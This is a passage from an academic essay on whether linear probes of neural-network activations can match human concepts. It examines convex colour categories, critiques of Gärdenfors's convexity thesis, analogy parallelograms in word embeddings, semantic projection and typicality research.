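The middle category's score is 16 at its prototype and 48 at x = 8, although x = 8 belongs to the rival category at 9. An analyst can see this only by comparing the two categories' scores. A linear map can therefore represent convex categories, but the analyst has to read several scores together and know which concepts compete with one another. For a category with neighbours on both sides, this goes beyond the readout claim.

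A probe may still appear to isolate such a category with one direction. If the model computes x² as well as x, the condition 9x − x² ≥ 16.25 is linear in x and x², and it holds exactly when x is between 2.5 and 6.5. The probe succeeds because the activations lie on a curve, but its score rises and then falls as x increases, so it no longer follows the human scale from cold to hot.

People also seem to find one-sided categories easier than intervals. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reviews experiments in which adults learned invented words for quantities. The adults learned "at least 3" better than "between 3 and 6", which is also convex, or "an even number", which has gaps. The advantage of "between 3 and 6" over "an even number" appeared only after the researchers accounted for differences in learning strategy. In simpler tasks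 with five objects, adults found one-sided rules easiest, then other convex rules, then rules with gaps. Baboons found one-sided and other convex rules equally easy, and both easier than rules with gaps.

### The evidence from colour

Testing whether a category is convex requires a space defined independently of the categories. For colour, we can use CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance approximates how different two colours look, whatever people call them. There are also good data on colour words. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes a project that collected names for 330 coloured chips from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages.

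The linguist Gerhard Jäger used these data to test Gärdenfors's thesis. His paper *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets* (2010) concludes that the data support the thesis for all languages, and his talk that year, *The semantics of color terms*, explains the method. Individual answers are very noisy, so Jäger first looked for the main patterns in how people across all languages applied their terms to the chips. Fifteen patterns accounted for 91.6% of the variation. He reconstructed each speaker's categories from such patterns, without using the chips' positions in colour space.

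For each speaker, he then trained a linear classifier on every pair of terms to separate their chips in CIELAB. The overlaps of the resulting half-spaces are convex by construction, so their accuracy measures how well convex regions match the speaker's categories. On average, these regions classified 93.7% of the chips correctly, and the number of patterns used in the reconstruction made little difference. In the summary of another talk, *Colors, features and power laws*, Jäger says that colour terms form convex regions "with a good approximation", which describes the result better than the title of his paper.

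The test is also fairly lenient. Almost all the chips lie on the surface of the colour solid, so the straight line between two of them usually passes through duller colours inside, which nobody had to name. In *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) show how lenient this kind of test is. They measured a category's convexity by dividing the number of its chips by the number in the smallest convex region that contains them. The languages scored high, but so did the 39 artificial variants of each language that the researchers made by shifting its whole system of categories around the hue circle. Only 13% of the real systems were more convex than all their variants.

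A different measure, efficiency, distinguished real systems from artificial ones much better. Imel and Zaslavsky call a system efficient if its words convey colours as accurately as possible for the amount of information they carry. Of the real systems, 93% were more efficient than all their variants. The researchers also generated 971,525 perfectly convex systems, many of which were very inefficient and looked nothing like a human language. The most efficient systems for colour are mostly convex, so the convexity of colour terms could be a by-product of efficient communication.

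There is some evidence that convexity itself helps learning. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained neural networks on artificial colour systems with seven categories each, and the networks learned the more convex systems better, even when the analysis controlled for whether flat boundaries could separate the categories. But a linear explanation of colour needs only that the categories are convex, whatever the cause, and both sides roughly agree that they are. The cause matters when someone extrapolates from colour to other domains, because efficiency need not produce convex categories there.

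Imel and Zaslavsky give two kinds of example of non-convex categories. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, has terms that grandparents and grandchildren use for each other, so one word covers both grandparents and grandchildren but not the generation between. They also prove that an optimally efficient system can be non-convex. Informally, "straight" can mean forwards or backwards and "turn" can mean left or right, so each word covers two opposite parts of the circle of directions. The kinship terms are a harder case for Gärdenfors than this proof, which assumes speakers for whom opposite directions are perfectly similar. In a space built from those speakers' similarity judgments, forwards and backwards would be the same point, so the category has a gap only on the physical circle.

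### When a word has a gap

Some words cover separate regions. "Bat" applies to an animal and to a piece of sports equipment, but to very little in between. A defender of convexity can answer that "bat" is two words that sound alike, each with a convex meaning. Dautriche and Chemla (2016), in *What Homophones Say about Words*, tested whether people learning a new word likewise infer that it is two words that sound alike.

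In the first experiment, 41 adults saw three animals that shared a name, such as "blicket". Two were close relatives and the third was a distant one. Participants then chose which of four other animals were also blickets. They picked the animal between the two close relatives 98% of the time, but the animal in the middle of the large gap between that pair and the third only 59% of the time. When an animal in that gap had another name, such as "bosa", the figure fell to 43%. With 40 other adults and invented shapes, the corresponding figures were 94%, 44% and 32%.

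So people do not automatically fill a large gap. This could mean that they accept a single meaning with a gap in it, or that they infer two words that sound the same. The second experiment used grammar to distinguish these possibilities. One can say "this is a bat" of an animal and "this is also a bat" of a baseball bat, but "these are two bats" sounds like a joke. Dautriche and Chemla showed people two separated pairs of animals. They told 43 people "these are four blickets", and another 44 "these are two blickets" and "these are also two blickets". Those who heard "these are four blickets" were more likely to include animals from the gap. The wording should make no difference if people accept a single meaning with a gap, but it should if the single sentence leads them to rule out two words and look for one continuous meaning.

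The wording had a modest effect, and the experiment cannot show which of the two sentences caused it. The space was also a biological family tree rather than a vector space, so "between" meant inside the smallest branch containing all the examples. Still, the result suggests that people prefer meanings without gaps. It also makes the convexity thesis harder to refute, because a defender can always claim that a word whose meaning has a gap is two words, unless there is independent evidence, such as the joke about bats, that it is one word.

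The unit of a linear explanation should therefore be a meaning rather than a word. A probe trained on pictures labelled "bat" would have to find one direction for two unrelated concepts.

### Hernández-Conde's objections

José Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that Gärdenfors has no compelling reason to require convexity. He points out that prototypes imply only the weaker condition that a region be star-shaped, meaning that a straight line inside the region connects the prototype to every member. A five-pointed star with the prototype at its center meets this condition, but the line between two neighboring tips passes outside the star, so it is not convex.

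The proof is short. Suppose O belongs to the category of prototype P, and A lies on the straight line between them. If a rival prototype Q were nearer to A than P is, then

OQ ≤ OA + AQ < OA + AP = OP

so Q would also be nearer to O, and O would not belong to P. The argument works for the city-block rule as well as the Euclidean one. But it does need the triangle inequality and distances that add up along a straight line, a combination that Tversky and Gati found to fail for separable dimensions, so even star-shaped regions are not guaranteed there.

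The derivation of convexity depends on Euclidean distance, because the |x|² terms cancel only for that distance. With city-block distance and prototypes at (0, 0) and (8, 4), the point (5, 0) is 5 from the first prototype and 7 from the second, and (1, 8) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, so both points belong to the first category. Their midpoint, (3, 4), is 7 from the first prototype and 5 from the second, so it belongs to the second category, and the first category is not convex. Hernández-Conde adds that the Euclidean rule may not be exactly right even for integral dimensions. In the general formula (Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|ʳ)^(1/r), r is 1 for city-block distance and 2 for Euclidean distance, and one experiment found the best fit at 1.7.

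Unequal weights can destroy convexity even in a Euclidean space. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and one fox may hesitate to call a new animal a fox. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples seen. The multiplier is 2 for the fox and about 1 for the dog. Suppose the dog prototype is at 0 on a line and the fox prototype is at 3. An animal counts as a fox if twice its distance from 3 is less than its distance from 0, which holds between 2 and 6. Everything below 2 or above 6 is a dog, so the dog category is in two pieces and is not even star-shaped.

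His remaining objections concern the way properties combine. The union of two convex regions need not be convex. Apples can be red or green, for example, but orange lies between red and green. Similarly, swans are black or white but not grey. Even when two properties are each convex, the combinations of them that fall under a concept may not form a convex region. Whether a hill counts as a mountain depends on both height and width, and nothing guarantees that the boundary between hills and mountains curves the way convexity requires.

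Gärdenfors (2019), in *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*, replied that Hernández-Conde had mistaken a testable hypothesis for a requirement. On this view, the many ways convexity could fail show how much the thesis predicts. In a draft of the reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, he accepts that prototypes imply only star-shaped regions and that non-Euclidean distances can produce non-convex regions, and says he knows of no data supporting the weighted rule. He argues that colour does not define swans. People would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in every other way, as Europeans did when they first saw black swans in Australia. The same argument presumably applies to red and green apples.

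He also notes that length, weight and temperature have no prototypes, although "long" and "heavy" still pick out convex regions. A single direction represents these one-sided concepts better than it represents others, because "heavy" applies more strongly the farther one goes in that direction.

Gärdenfors is right that a possible counterexample does not refute an empirical law. But the law can be tested only where someone has specified the space independently, and he admits that his prediction about shapes cannot be tested directly until he specifies the structure of the shape domain. His concession about distances also weakens his explanation of the law. Where distance is not Euclidean, the nearest-prototype rule can conflict with convexity, so it can no longer explain why categories should be convex.

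Evidence for convexity is weakest for concepts that span several domains, as Corina Strößner pointed out in *Criteria for naturalness in conceptual spaces* (2022). Most arguments for convexity concern single-domain concepts such as colours, but birds, apples and cats are better examples of natural concepts. Suppose one region covers a fruit's colours from green to red and another covers its tastes from sour to sweet. Combining them freely gives a convex rectangle that includes sweet green fruit and sour red fruit as readily as sour green fruit and sweet red fruit. The rectangle therefore omits the correlation between colour and taste that people use to judge ripeness. Strößner proposes representing multi-domain concepts by the associations between their domains and by probabilities.

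### Convexity inside neural networks

Convexity is a useful property to look for in models because linear maps cannot bend straight lines. If a linear map sends two activations into a convex human category, it also sends every activation between them there, so the activations it assigns to the category form a convex region. If a network's own "dog" region is not convex at some layer, no linear map from that layer to a convex human category can match the network's classifications exactly. Unlike the cosine between two directions, convexity in the straight-line sense does not depend on which linear coordinates the network uses.

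Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, developed two ways to measure convexity. For the Euclidean score, they take two inputs that the network assigns to the same class, mark ten equally spaced points on the straight line between their activations, and run each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the network still assigns to that class. For the graph score, they link every activation to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path through these links from one member of the class to another. The score is the share of intermediate activations on the path that belong to the class. A banana-shaped region can have a low Euclidean score and a high graph score.

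In the last layer, the Euclidean score is perfect by construction. A standard classifier computes a linear score wₖ·x + bₖ for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which keeps their order. The network thus chooses class k over class j whenever

(wₖ − wⱼ)·x ≥ bⱼ − bₖ

In the last layer, the points where one class scores higher than another form a half-space. The region for each class is an intersection of these half-spaces, as it is when each point is assigned to its nearest prototype. The region would be convex even if the network had learned nothing, so convexity is informative only in earlier layers and is no evidence in the last layer that the network has acquired human-like concepts.

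Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in these layers of five networks, which processed photographs, movement data from wristbands, spoken digits, newsgroup posts and images of blood cells. The number of classes ranged from four kinds of activity to 1,000 kinds of object. They compared each network before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. To obtain classes before fine-tuning, they trained a linear layer on top of the otherwise unchanged network. In all five networks, convexity was well above the level for random labels, and fine-tuning generally increased it. The scores cannot be compared across kinds of data because they depend on the number of classes and examples.

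The researchers also asked whether convexity helps a network learn, as Gärdenfors expects it to help people. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be recognised better afterwards. The researchers call this a strong association, but the correlations were only 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. Convexity therefore accounted for about 5% or 6% of the variation between classes, which is weak support for a link with learning. The finding that regions are roughly convex in the earlier layers is more solid, but these are the regions that the network assigns to each class, and nobody compared their arrangement with people's similarity judgments.

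### Adding convex regions together

A photograph of a brown rabbit on grass involves many concepts at once, so a class region for the whole picture reveals little about how a model combines them. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an account of how DINOv2 does this. Meta trained this vision model without labels, and it computes a separate activation vector for each small patch of a picture. The researchers started from the linear representation hypothesis and trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 32,000 directions.

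Several findings did not fit well with the idea that each representation combines a few nearly perpendicular directions. The representations were partly dense, with many directions active at once, and the dictionary's directions were more alike than nearly perpendicular ones would be. The representations of a single image's patches also formed a connected, low-dimensional cloud, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position.

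Fel and colleagues therefore suggested that each activation is a sum of points from several convex regions. The corners of each region are archetypes, and a point inside it is a mixture of them. The activation for a patch of rabbit fur might be the sum of a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals, one near "brown" in a region for colours and one near "fluffy" in a region for textures. This is the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, named after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums that take one point from each region. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal line segment and a vertical one is a filled rectangle. The Minkowski sum of convex regions is also convex.

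The model's design makes this plausible. DINOv2 is a transformer, a network whose layers contain several attention heads. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, so its output lies in the convex region that those vectors span. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads. But the layers also contain nonlinear steps, and the oddities that Fel and colleagues found in the dictionary could have other causes. The evidence is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

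They explicitly connect their proposal to Gärdenfors, and separate regions for colour and texture resemble his domains. But his best example of a concept, the prototype, lies near the middle of its region, whereas theirs, the archetype, is a corner. Their hypothesis also limits how far an activation can meaningfully move towards a concept, which a concept direction does not. Moving it from "grey" towards "brown" makes sense until it reaches the "brown" corner, and going farther takes it out of the region.

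In practice, it is difficult to identify the regions because different sets of regions can have the same Minkowski sum. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. One analyst could therefore explain a cloud of activations with three domains of two archetypes each, while another could explain the same cloud with two domains of three archetypes each. To decide between them, they would need further evidence, such as which vectors each attention head averages or which division people recognise.

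## Whether relations and properties are directions

The relation claim covers differences between concepts as well as distances and regions, because a linear map turns equal steps in activation space into equal steps in human concept space. If M is the map and B − A = D − C, then M(B) − M(A) = M(D) − M(C). For example, if the activations for "king" and "queen" differ by the same vector as those for "man" and "woman", every linear map will put the same step between the members of each pair. This is correct only if people regard the two relations as the same. Psychologists have used analogies to study whether they do, since an analogy requires people to find the same relation in two pairs of concepts.

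### Analogies as parallelograms

In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed a geometric model of analogy. Each concept is a point, and the relation between two concepts is the vector from one to the other. The answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" is the concept nearest to the point B − A + C, which completes a parallelogram with A, B and C. For "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", suppose a rat is at (1, 2), a pig at (5, 3) and a goat at (4, 1). Then B − A + C is (8, 2), and the answer is the animal nearest to it, perhaps a cow. Rumelhart and Abrahamson obtained the animals' positions from multidimensional scaling, and the model worked well for this small set of words.

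Word embeddings revived the idea four decades later. An embedding gives every word a vector, often of 300 numbers, based on which words occur near it in a large body of text. GloVe, one of the best known, counts how often each pair of words occurs close together. It then chooses the vectors so that the scalar product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of their count. GloVe is not trained on analogies, yet the vector for "king" − "man" + "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

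How often this works depends on the test. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that GloVe's reported accuracy was 75% on one set of analogies but below 30% on a larger set. Linzen (2016) showed in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* that even correct answers can be misleading, because the usual scoring does not separate consistent steps from closeness between words. This is partly because it excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Suppose "king" is at (10, 1), "queen" is at (10, 2), and the step from "man" to "woman" is (0.2, 0.1). The prediction is then (10.2, 1.1), and the nearest word is "king". Once the scoring excludes "king", "queen" becomes the answer, although the step from "king" to "queen" is (0, 1), which points in a quite different direction.

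### Which relations people judge to be the same

Parallelograms in an embedding are evidence about people only if people also judge the relations to be alike. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested this in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* with 6,200 comparisons between word pairs, covering ten types of relation. Participants rated how similar the relations in the two pairs were from 1 to 7, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the cosine between the pairs' difference vectors.

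The fit varied widely between types of relation. The cosine predicted ratings best for the type that includes pairs of an agent and an instrument, such as farmer and tractor. It failed completely for similar words such as "car" and "auto", for contrasts such as "old" and "young", and for things paired with an attribute they lack, such as fire and cold. A measure that also uses the length of the difference vectors improved predictions for the last two, but the fit was still worse than for most other types.

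Some of these failures follow from the geometry. Suppose that "is the opposite of" were a fixed vector v. Young is the opposite of old, so young − old = v. Old is also the opposite of young, so old − young = v. Then v = −v, so v is zero and both words sit at the same point. The same holds for every symmetric relation, including "means the same as". A zero vector is roughly right for synonyms, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the length of the difference vector represents similarity better than its direction does. But a zero vector is wrong for opposites. A single pair of opposites can still define a direction, such as the one from young to old, but oppositeness in general cannot be a direction.

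Another difficulty is that two words can stand in several relations at once. Chen and colleagues showed people one pair of words, asked them to think of the relation, and then showed them another pair to compare with it. They did this for 500 comparisons in both orders, with about 50 ratings for each order. Reversing the order changed the average rating significantly in 77 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 25. After "angry: smile", people gave "exhausted: run" an average of 4.76, probably because anger makes people less likely to smile, as exhaustion makes them less likely to run. In the opposite order the average was 2.36. Someone who sees "exhausted: run" first may think instead that running makes people exhausted, which doesn't fit the second pair because smiling doesn't make people angry.

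Comparisons of relations can also violate the triangle inequality, as comparisons of single items sometimes do. Chen and colleagues made up 12 sets of three pairs in which they expected this, and collected 20 ratings of each analogy. One set was nurse: patient, mother: baby and frog: tadpole. The later journal version of the work, *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020), lists the average ratings:

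| Analogy | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| nurse: patient and mother: baby | 5.55 |
| mother: baby and frog: tadpole | 6.35 |
| nurse: patient and frog: tadpole | 2.45 |

A mother cares for her baby as a nurse cares for a patient, and the baby is her offspring as a tadpole is a frog's. But a nurse is not related to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole. Across all 12 sets of such analogies, the average ratings were 5.44 and 5.43 for the two that should work and 2.99 for the one that should not.

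Chen and colleagues conclude that such violations are a problem for any vector space model. That seems too strong. Let one axis stand for care and another for parenthood, so that nurse → patient is (1, 0), mother → baby is (1, 1) and frog → tadpole is (0, 1). The mother pair then has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two pairs, which have a cosine of 0 with each other, matching the pattern of two good analogies and one bad one. Peterson and colleagues used the same product test as Yearsley and colleagues, which assumes Shepard's law, and found reliable violations in 9 of the 12 sets. If one instead rescales the average ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treats them as cosines, the angles obey the triangle inequality in 8 of the 12 sets. The set with the nurse, mother and frog still violates it, with angles of 41, 27 and 76 degrees, but by much less.

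So a vector space can fit much of this pattern, although the embeddings that Chen and colleagues tested did not. The cosines did not differ reliably between the good analogies and the bad ones in either GloVe or word2vec, another widely used embedding. The effects of order are harder to explain, because a cosine is the same in either order. Peterson and colleagues accept that a model could recompute the relation in each context and still represent each word as a point. Their results rule out a single fixed difference vector for each pair of words.

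### Producing analogies and judging them

The parallelogram model was originally an account of how people complete analogies, but it predicts their answers less well than a much cruder rule. Peterson and colleagues collected about 30 answers to each of several hundred questions, such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?" For each question, they ranked GloVe's 2.2 million words by closeness to B − A + C (here, riddle − answer + key), and again by closeness to C alone (key), which ignores the relation. When the two rankings placed an answer differently, the answer ranked higher by closeness to C 57% of the time. The parallelogram was slightly better at predicting the most common answer to each question, but the difference was not statistically significant.

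Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, considered another explanation, that people recognise good analogies but are not very good at producing them. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 40 answers per problem from each. They then had 390 people rate how well 4,048 completed analogies, some from people and some from models, preserved the relation.

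Raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to those of people, though by no more than 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Liu and colleagues measured how well each answer completed a parallelogram in GloVe and found that this predicted the models' advantage. An increase of one standard deviation in the models' lead in parallelogram fit was associated with an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in their lead in ratings, after controlling for word frequency and similarity to the analogy's third word. Answers more similar to the third word got slightly lower ratings, and rarer words got higher ones. For example, when the analogy was "diary is to person as crown is to what?", people rated the models' "monarch" above the best human answer, "king".

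When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers to each problem, no model did better than people, and two did slightly worse. These answers made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models', so the models had been ahead mainly because people also gave many weaker answers. Parallelogram fit still predicted about as well as before whether raters preferred the human answer or the model's.

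How people judge analogies matters more for a linear explanation than how they complete them. Human concept space could represent which relations people regard as the same even if people could not think of the right word unaided. The success of the cruder rule, which predicts answers by their closeness to C, is therefore weaker evidence against the relation claim than it first appears. That success may not reflect a human weakness, since closeness to C also predicted the models' answers better overall. As Liu and colleagues point out, the last word of a good analogy usually resembles C anyway, as "queen" resembles "king".

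But the parallelogram model also fails to match some human judgments, as shown by the failures for similar words and contrasts, the effects of order, and the nurse, mother and frog examples. Across individual answers, the correlation between parallelogram fit and people's ratings was below 0.2, so fit accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Liu and colleagues then trained a transformation of the GloVe vectors on 123,454 other analogies to make the parallelograms more exact. This raised one measure of the correlation from 0.16 to 0.24, still only about 6% of the variation, and doubled the share of human answers that the model ranked first, from 4.8% to 9.8%.

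Some of what remains is probably due to ambiguity. A diary can be by a person or about a person, so "biography" can correctly be paired with either "author" or "subject". No single vector from "diary" to "person" can predict both equally well.

The findings above all concern GloVe. Liu and colleagues also looked for parallelograms in the four models whose activations they could record. These predicted people's ratings much less well, with a standardised effect between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. A model can evidently produce good analogies even if its raw activations for the four words do not form a neat parallelogram.

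This does not rule out a linear explanation, because activations carry much besides meaning, and a linear map can discard the rest. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) found that analogies worked only somewhat well in the raw activations of the language model Llama-2-7b. The paper then used the weights of certain attention heads to isolate a smaller subspace for word meaning, where "king" − "man" + "woman" landed near "queen". Another set of heads gave a subspace in which the same arithmetic worked for spelling, such as finding a word's first letter. This supports the relation claim within a subspace, but an analyst has to know which subspace to use.

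### Properties as lines between opposites

A property such as size seems a better candidate for a direction than most relations, because it has two ends. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) draw a line in GloVe from "small" to "big" and project the vectors for animals onto it, which ranks the animals by size. Projecting the same vectors onto the line from "safe" to "dangerous" gives a different ranking. A dolphin and an alligator can therefore be close in size and far apart in danger, which a single distance between the two words could not show.

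To make the line less dependent on particular words, Grand and colleagues used three words for each end, such as "small", "little" and "tiny" against "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine resulting lines. If size were exactly one direction, all nine would be parallel. On average, the cosine between one line and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, compared with 0.10 between lines for different properties. Lines for the same property therefore point in partly similar directions, but they are far from parallel.

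The researchers compared the projections with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property. For each combination, 25 people placed every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The median correlation was 0.47, or 0.52 after adjusting for noise in the ratings. For a typical combination, the projection and the ratings agreed on which of two items was, for example, bigger or more dangerous 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were statistically significant for 32 of the 52 combinations. When the researchers used the words for only one end of the line, the median correlation fell to 0.06.

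The successes and failures depend on the category as well as the property:

| Property | Category with the best fit | Category with the worst fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | First names (0.94) | Animals (0.70) |
| Danger | Weather (0.79) | Sports (0.38) |
| Size | Mythological creatures (0.70) | Cities (0.14) |
| Intelligence | First names (0.65) | Animals (0.08) |
| Cost | US states (0.02) | Cities (−0.16) |

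The directions for gender and danger worked for every category that Grand and colleagues tried. The same direction for size worked for animals and mythological creatures but not for cities. This is evidence against the whole-space claim, at least for GloVe, because one direction for size does not work for everything that people can rank by size.

People largely agreed with one another even where the projection failed, so the failures don't show that people lack these scales. When the researchers split the raters for each combination in half, the median correlation between the two halves was 0.94. The projection of animals correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of size but at only 0.07 with their ratings of weight, although heavier animals are mostly bigger. The problem is more likely with the line, perhaps because words such as "light" have other common meanings. The only clear failures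 among the raters were on four further combinations, including cities by temperature and clothing by size, which Grand and colleagues dropped because the raters hardly agreed.

High agreement supports the readout claim in its graded form, since it shows that people can consistently order things by a property. It is weaker evidence that human concepts have a geometry of their own. A slider records one number for each animal however the person thinks about the property, so it would place animals along a straight line even for a complex notion like intelligence.

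### Where the relation claim holds

Evidence from language models helps distinguish relations that cannot be directions from those that a particular model has failed to learn. Lee and colleagues list studies of Llama-2-7B that found consistent directions for gender, plurals, translation, and countries and their capitals, but not for parts and wholes. In two other language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but not for those whose members appear together less often, such as company and chief executive.

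The missing direction for chief executives seems to come from the models' training. People easily see that two executives have the same relation to their companies, and each company usually has only one chief executive, so nothing in the relation itself prevents it from being a direction. But a whole has many parts. If adding the same vector v to car gave both engine and wheel, then engine and wheel would be the same point. However good the model is, a relation that links one thing to many cannot be a single exact vector, although the vectors between the related pairs may still point in roughly the same direction.

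The idea that a relation is a direction is therefore most plausible for relations that change one attribute, leave the others alone and give each thing a single counterpart, such as king and queen or France and Paris. Treating a property as a direction is also plausible when the property has two clear ends and people order things along it consistently, as they do with danger, provided that the analyst checks the direction separately in each category. A fixed direction is unsuited to representing similarity, opposition, or the relation between parts and wholes. Pairs with several relations, such as mother and baby, are an intermediate case. A direction can represent each relation, but which one people use depends on what they compare the pair with.

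## Graded membership and combined concepts

People rank the members of ordinary categories from better to worse examples. A projection also ranks them, but not necessarily in the same order. If a probe for "bird" scores a robin above a penguin, as people do, the agreement may be a coincidence, because the score and the human ranking can have different causes. A linear map also makes it easy to combine concepts by adding their directions, but people do not seem to form the concept of a pet fish by adding "pet" and "fish".

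### Typicality and uncertain borders

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured typicality by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well an item fits their "idea or image" of a category. Among 20 items of furniture, chairs ranked as the most typical and telephones as the least. Among vehicles, cars ranked as the most typical and elevators as the least.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of these ratings. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items from six categories. Each attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. If 12 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, for example, "has wheels" adds 12 to a car's total. Items ranked in nearly the same order by family resemblance as by typicality, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical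 vehicles shared 36 attributes, and the five least typical shared 2. No category had more than one attribute that applied to all 20 items, so a list of necessary features could hardly explain how people use these words.

These results fit a geometric account well. When other participants rated the similarity of all pairs of items within a category, multidimensional scaling placed the most typical items near the centre of the map. In the five categories tested, distance from the centre correlated with family resemblance at 0.89 or more. Brain recordings also fit this account. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* (Folstein and Dieciuc, 2019) describes a study in which objects that people rated as more typical produced brain activity patterns closer to their category's average.

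A penguin is an atypical bird but certainly a bird, so typicality is not the same as membership. But membership can also be uncertain. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, and repeated the questions a month later. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but disagreed about bookends. Across all items, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. The corresponding rates in a later replication were 19% and 10%.

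Someone who changes their answer about whether an item belongs to a category may have become more or less strict, or may have switched to a different criterion. To distinguish these explanations, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked 60 students the same 132 membership questions twice. They fitted a model with two groups of people for each category, each with its own ranking of the items. A group that cares about competition ranks chess high among sports, for instance, while a group that cares about physical effort ranks it low. Within a group, people differ only in how high an item must rank before they accept it. The model placed 73% of the students in different groups on the two occasions for at least one of six categories. The researchers had selected categories in which earlier participants fell into two groups, so the figure may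 be lower for other categories. For a linear probe, a change in strictness only moves the cutoff, whereas a change of criterion requires a different direction.

Typicality and membership usually go together. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), the psychologist James Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data for 482 items. He found a correlation of 0.89 between an item's average typicality and the share of people who accepted it as a member of the category. But people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. Among items that were about equally typical of fish, in the middle of the range, the share of people who accepted them as fish ranged from 20% to 90%.

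People judge some examples of a concept to be better than others even when the concept has an exact definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found this for "odd number" in *What some concepts might not be*. Educated adults likewise call 400 a better even number than 798, although both are equally even. Differences in typicality are therefore no evidence that membership comes in degrees.

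Suppose a probe for "even number" gives a higher score to 400 than to 798. This could mean that the model represents 400 as a more typical even number, that it treats evenness as a matter of degree, or that it is less certain about 798. Uncertainty is the most literal reading, because analysts usually train a probe on yes-or-no labels and convert its score into the probability of a "yes". But someone who glimpses an animal in fog can be 60% sure that it is a dog without thinking that it is only partly a dog or an atypical one. To find out which quantity a probe tracks, an analyst has to compare its scores with different human data for different readings, such as typicality ratings for one and the share of people who accept each item for another.

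### Three ways to get degrees from geometry

In a prototype account such as Gärdenfors's, an item is typical if it lies close to the prototype. In an exemplar account, people compare the item with individual examples they remember. A linear probe's score instead measures how far the item lies beyond a boundary.

Suppose the known members of a category lie at 5, 6, 10 and 11 on a line. Their average, 8, is the prototype. A rival category has its prototype at 0, so the boundary is at 4, and a probe might give an item at x the score x − 4. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law, the prototype score is e^(−|x − 8|), and the exemplar score is the sum of the item's similarities to the four known members.

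| Position of the item | Prototype score | Exemplar score | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16 |

Each rule gives a different best example. The item at 20 has by far the highest probe score, although it resembles neither the prototype nor any known member.

People can use more than one of these rules for the same category. In experiments that Hampton reviews, Lance Rips and Allan Collins showed participants a graph of the heights in a mixed group, such as schoolchildren and their fathers. Participants judged someone of average height to be more typical of the group than someone of a common child's or father's height, but less likely to belong to it. Their typicality judgments followed the prototype and their likelihood judgments followed the examples. A linear probe on height fits neither, because it must give its highest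 score to the tallest or the shortest person.

The boundary can also depend on how much the members of a category vary. In another experiment, Rips asked about objects halfway between two categories, such as a disc midway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. People chose the more variable category (pizza in this example) 63% of the time, but 69% of their similarity judgments favoured the less variable one. Hampton points out that a prototype account can explain this if each category has its own threshold, so that a coin must be much closer to its prototype than a pizza must be to its own. A linear probe can likewise move its cutoff, but its score then no longer shows which prototype is closer.

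A projection does track distance to a prototype if all activations have the same length. The squared distance from an activation x to a prototype p is |x|² − 2x·p + |p|². When lengths are equal, only the middle term varies between items, so the activation with the highest projection onto p is also the closest to p. If lengths differ, an analyst needs several coordinates to calculate the distance. Measuring typicality then requires more than the readout claim, because the map must also preserve distances.

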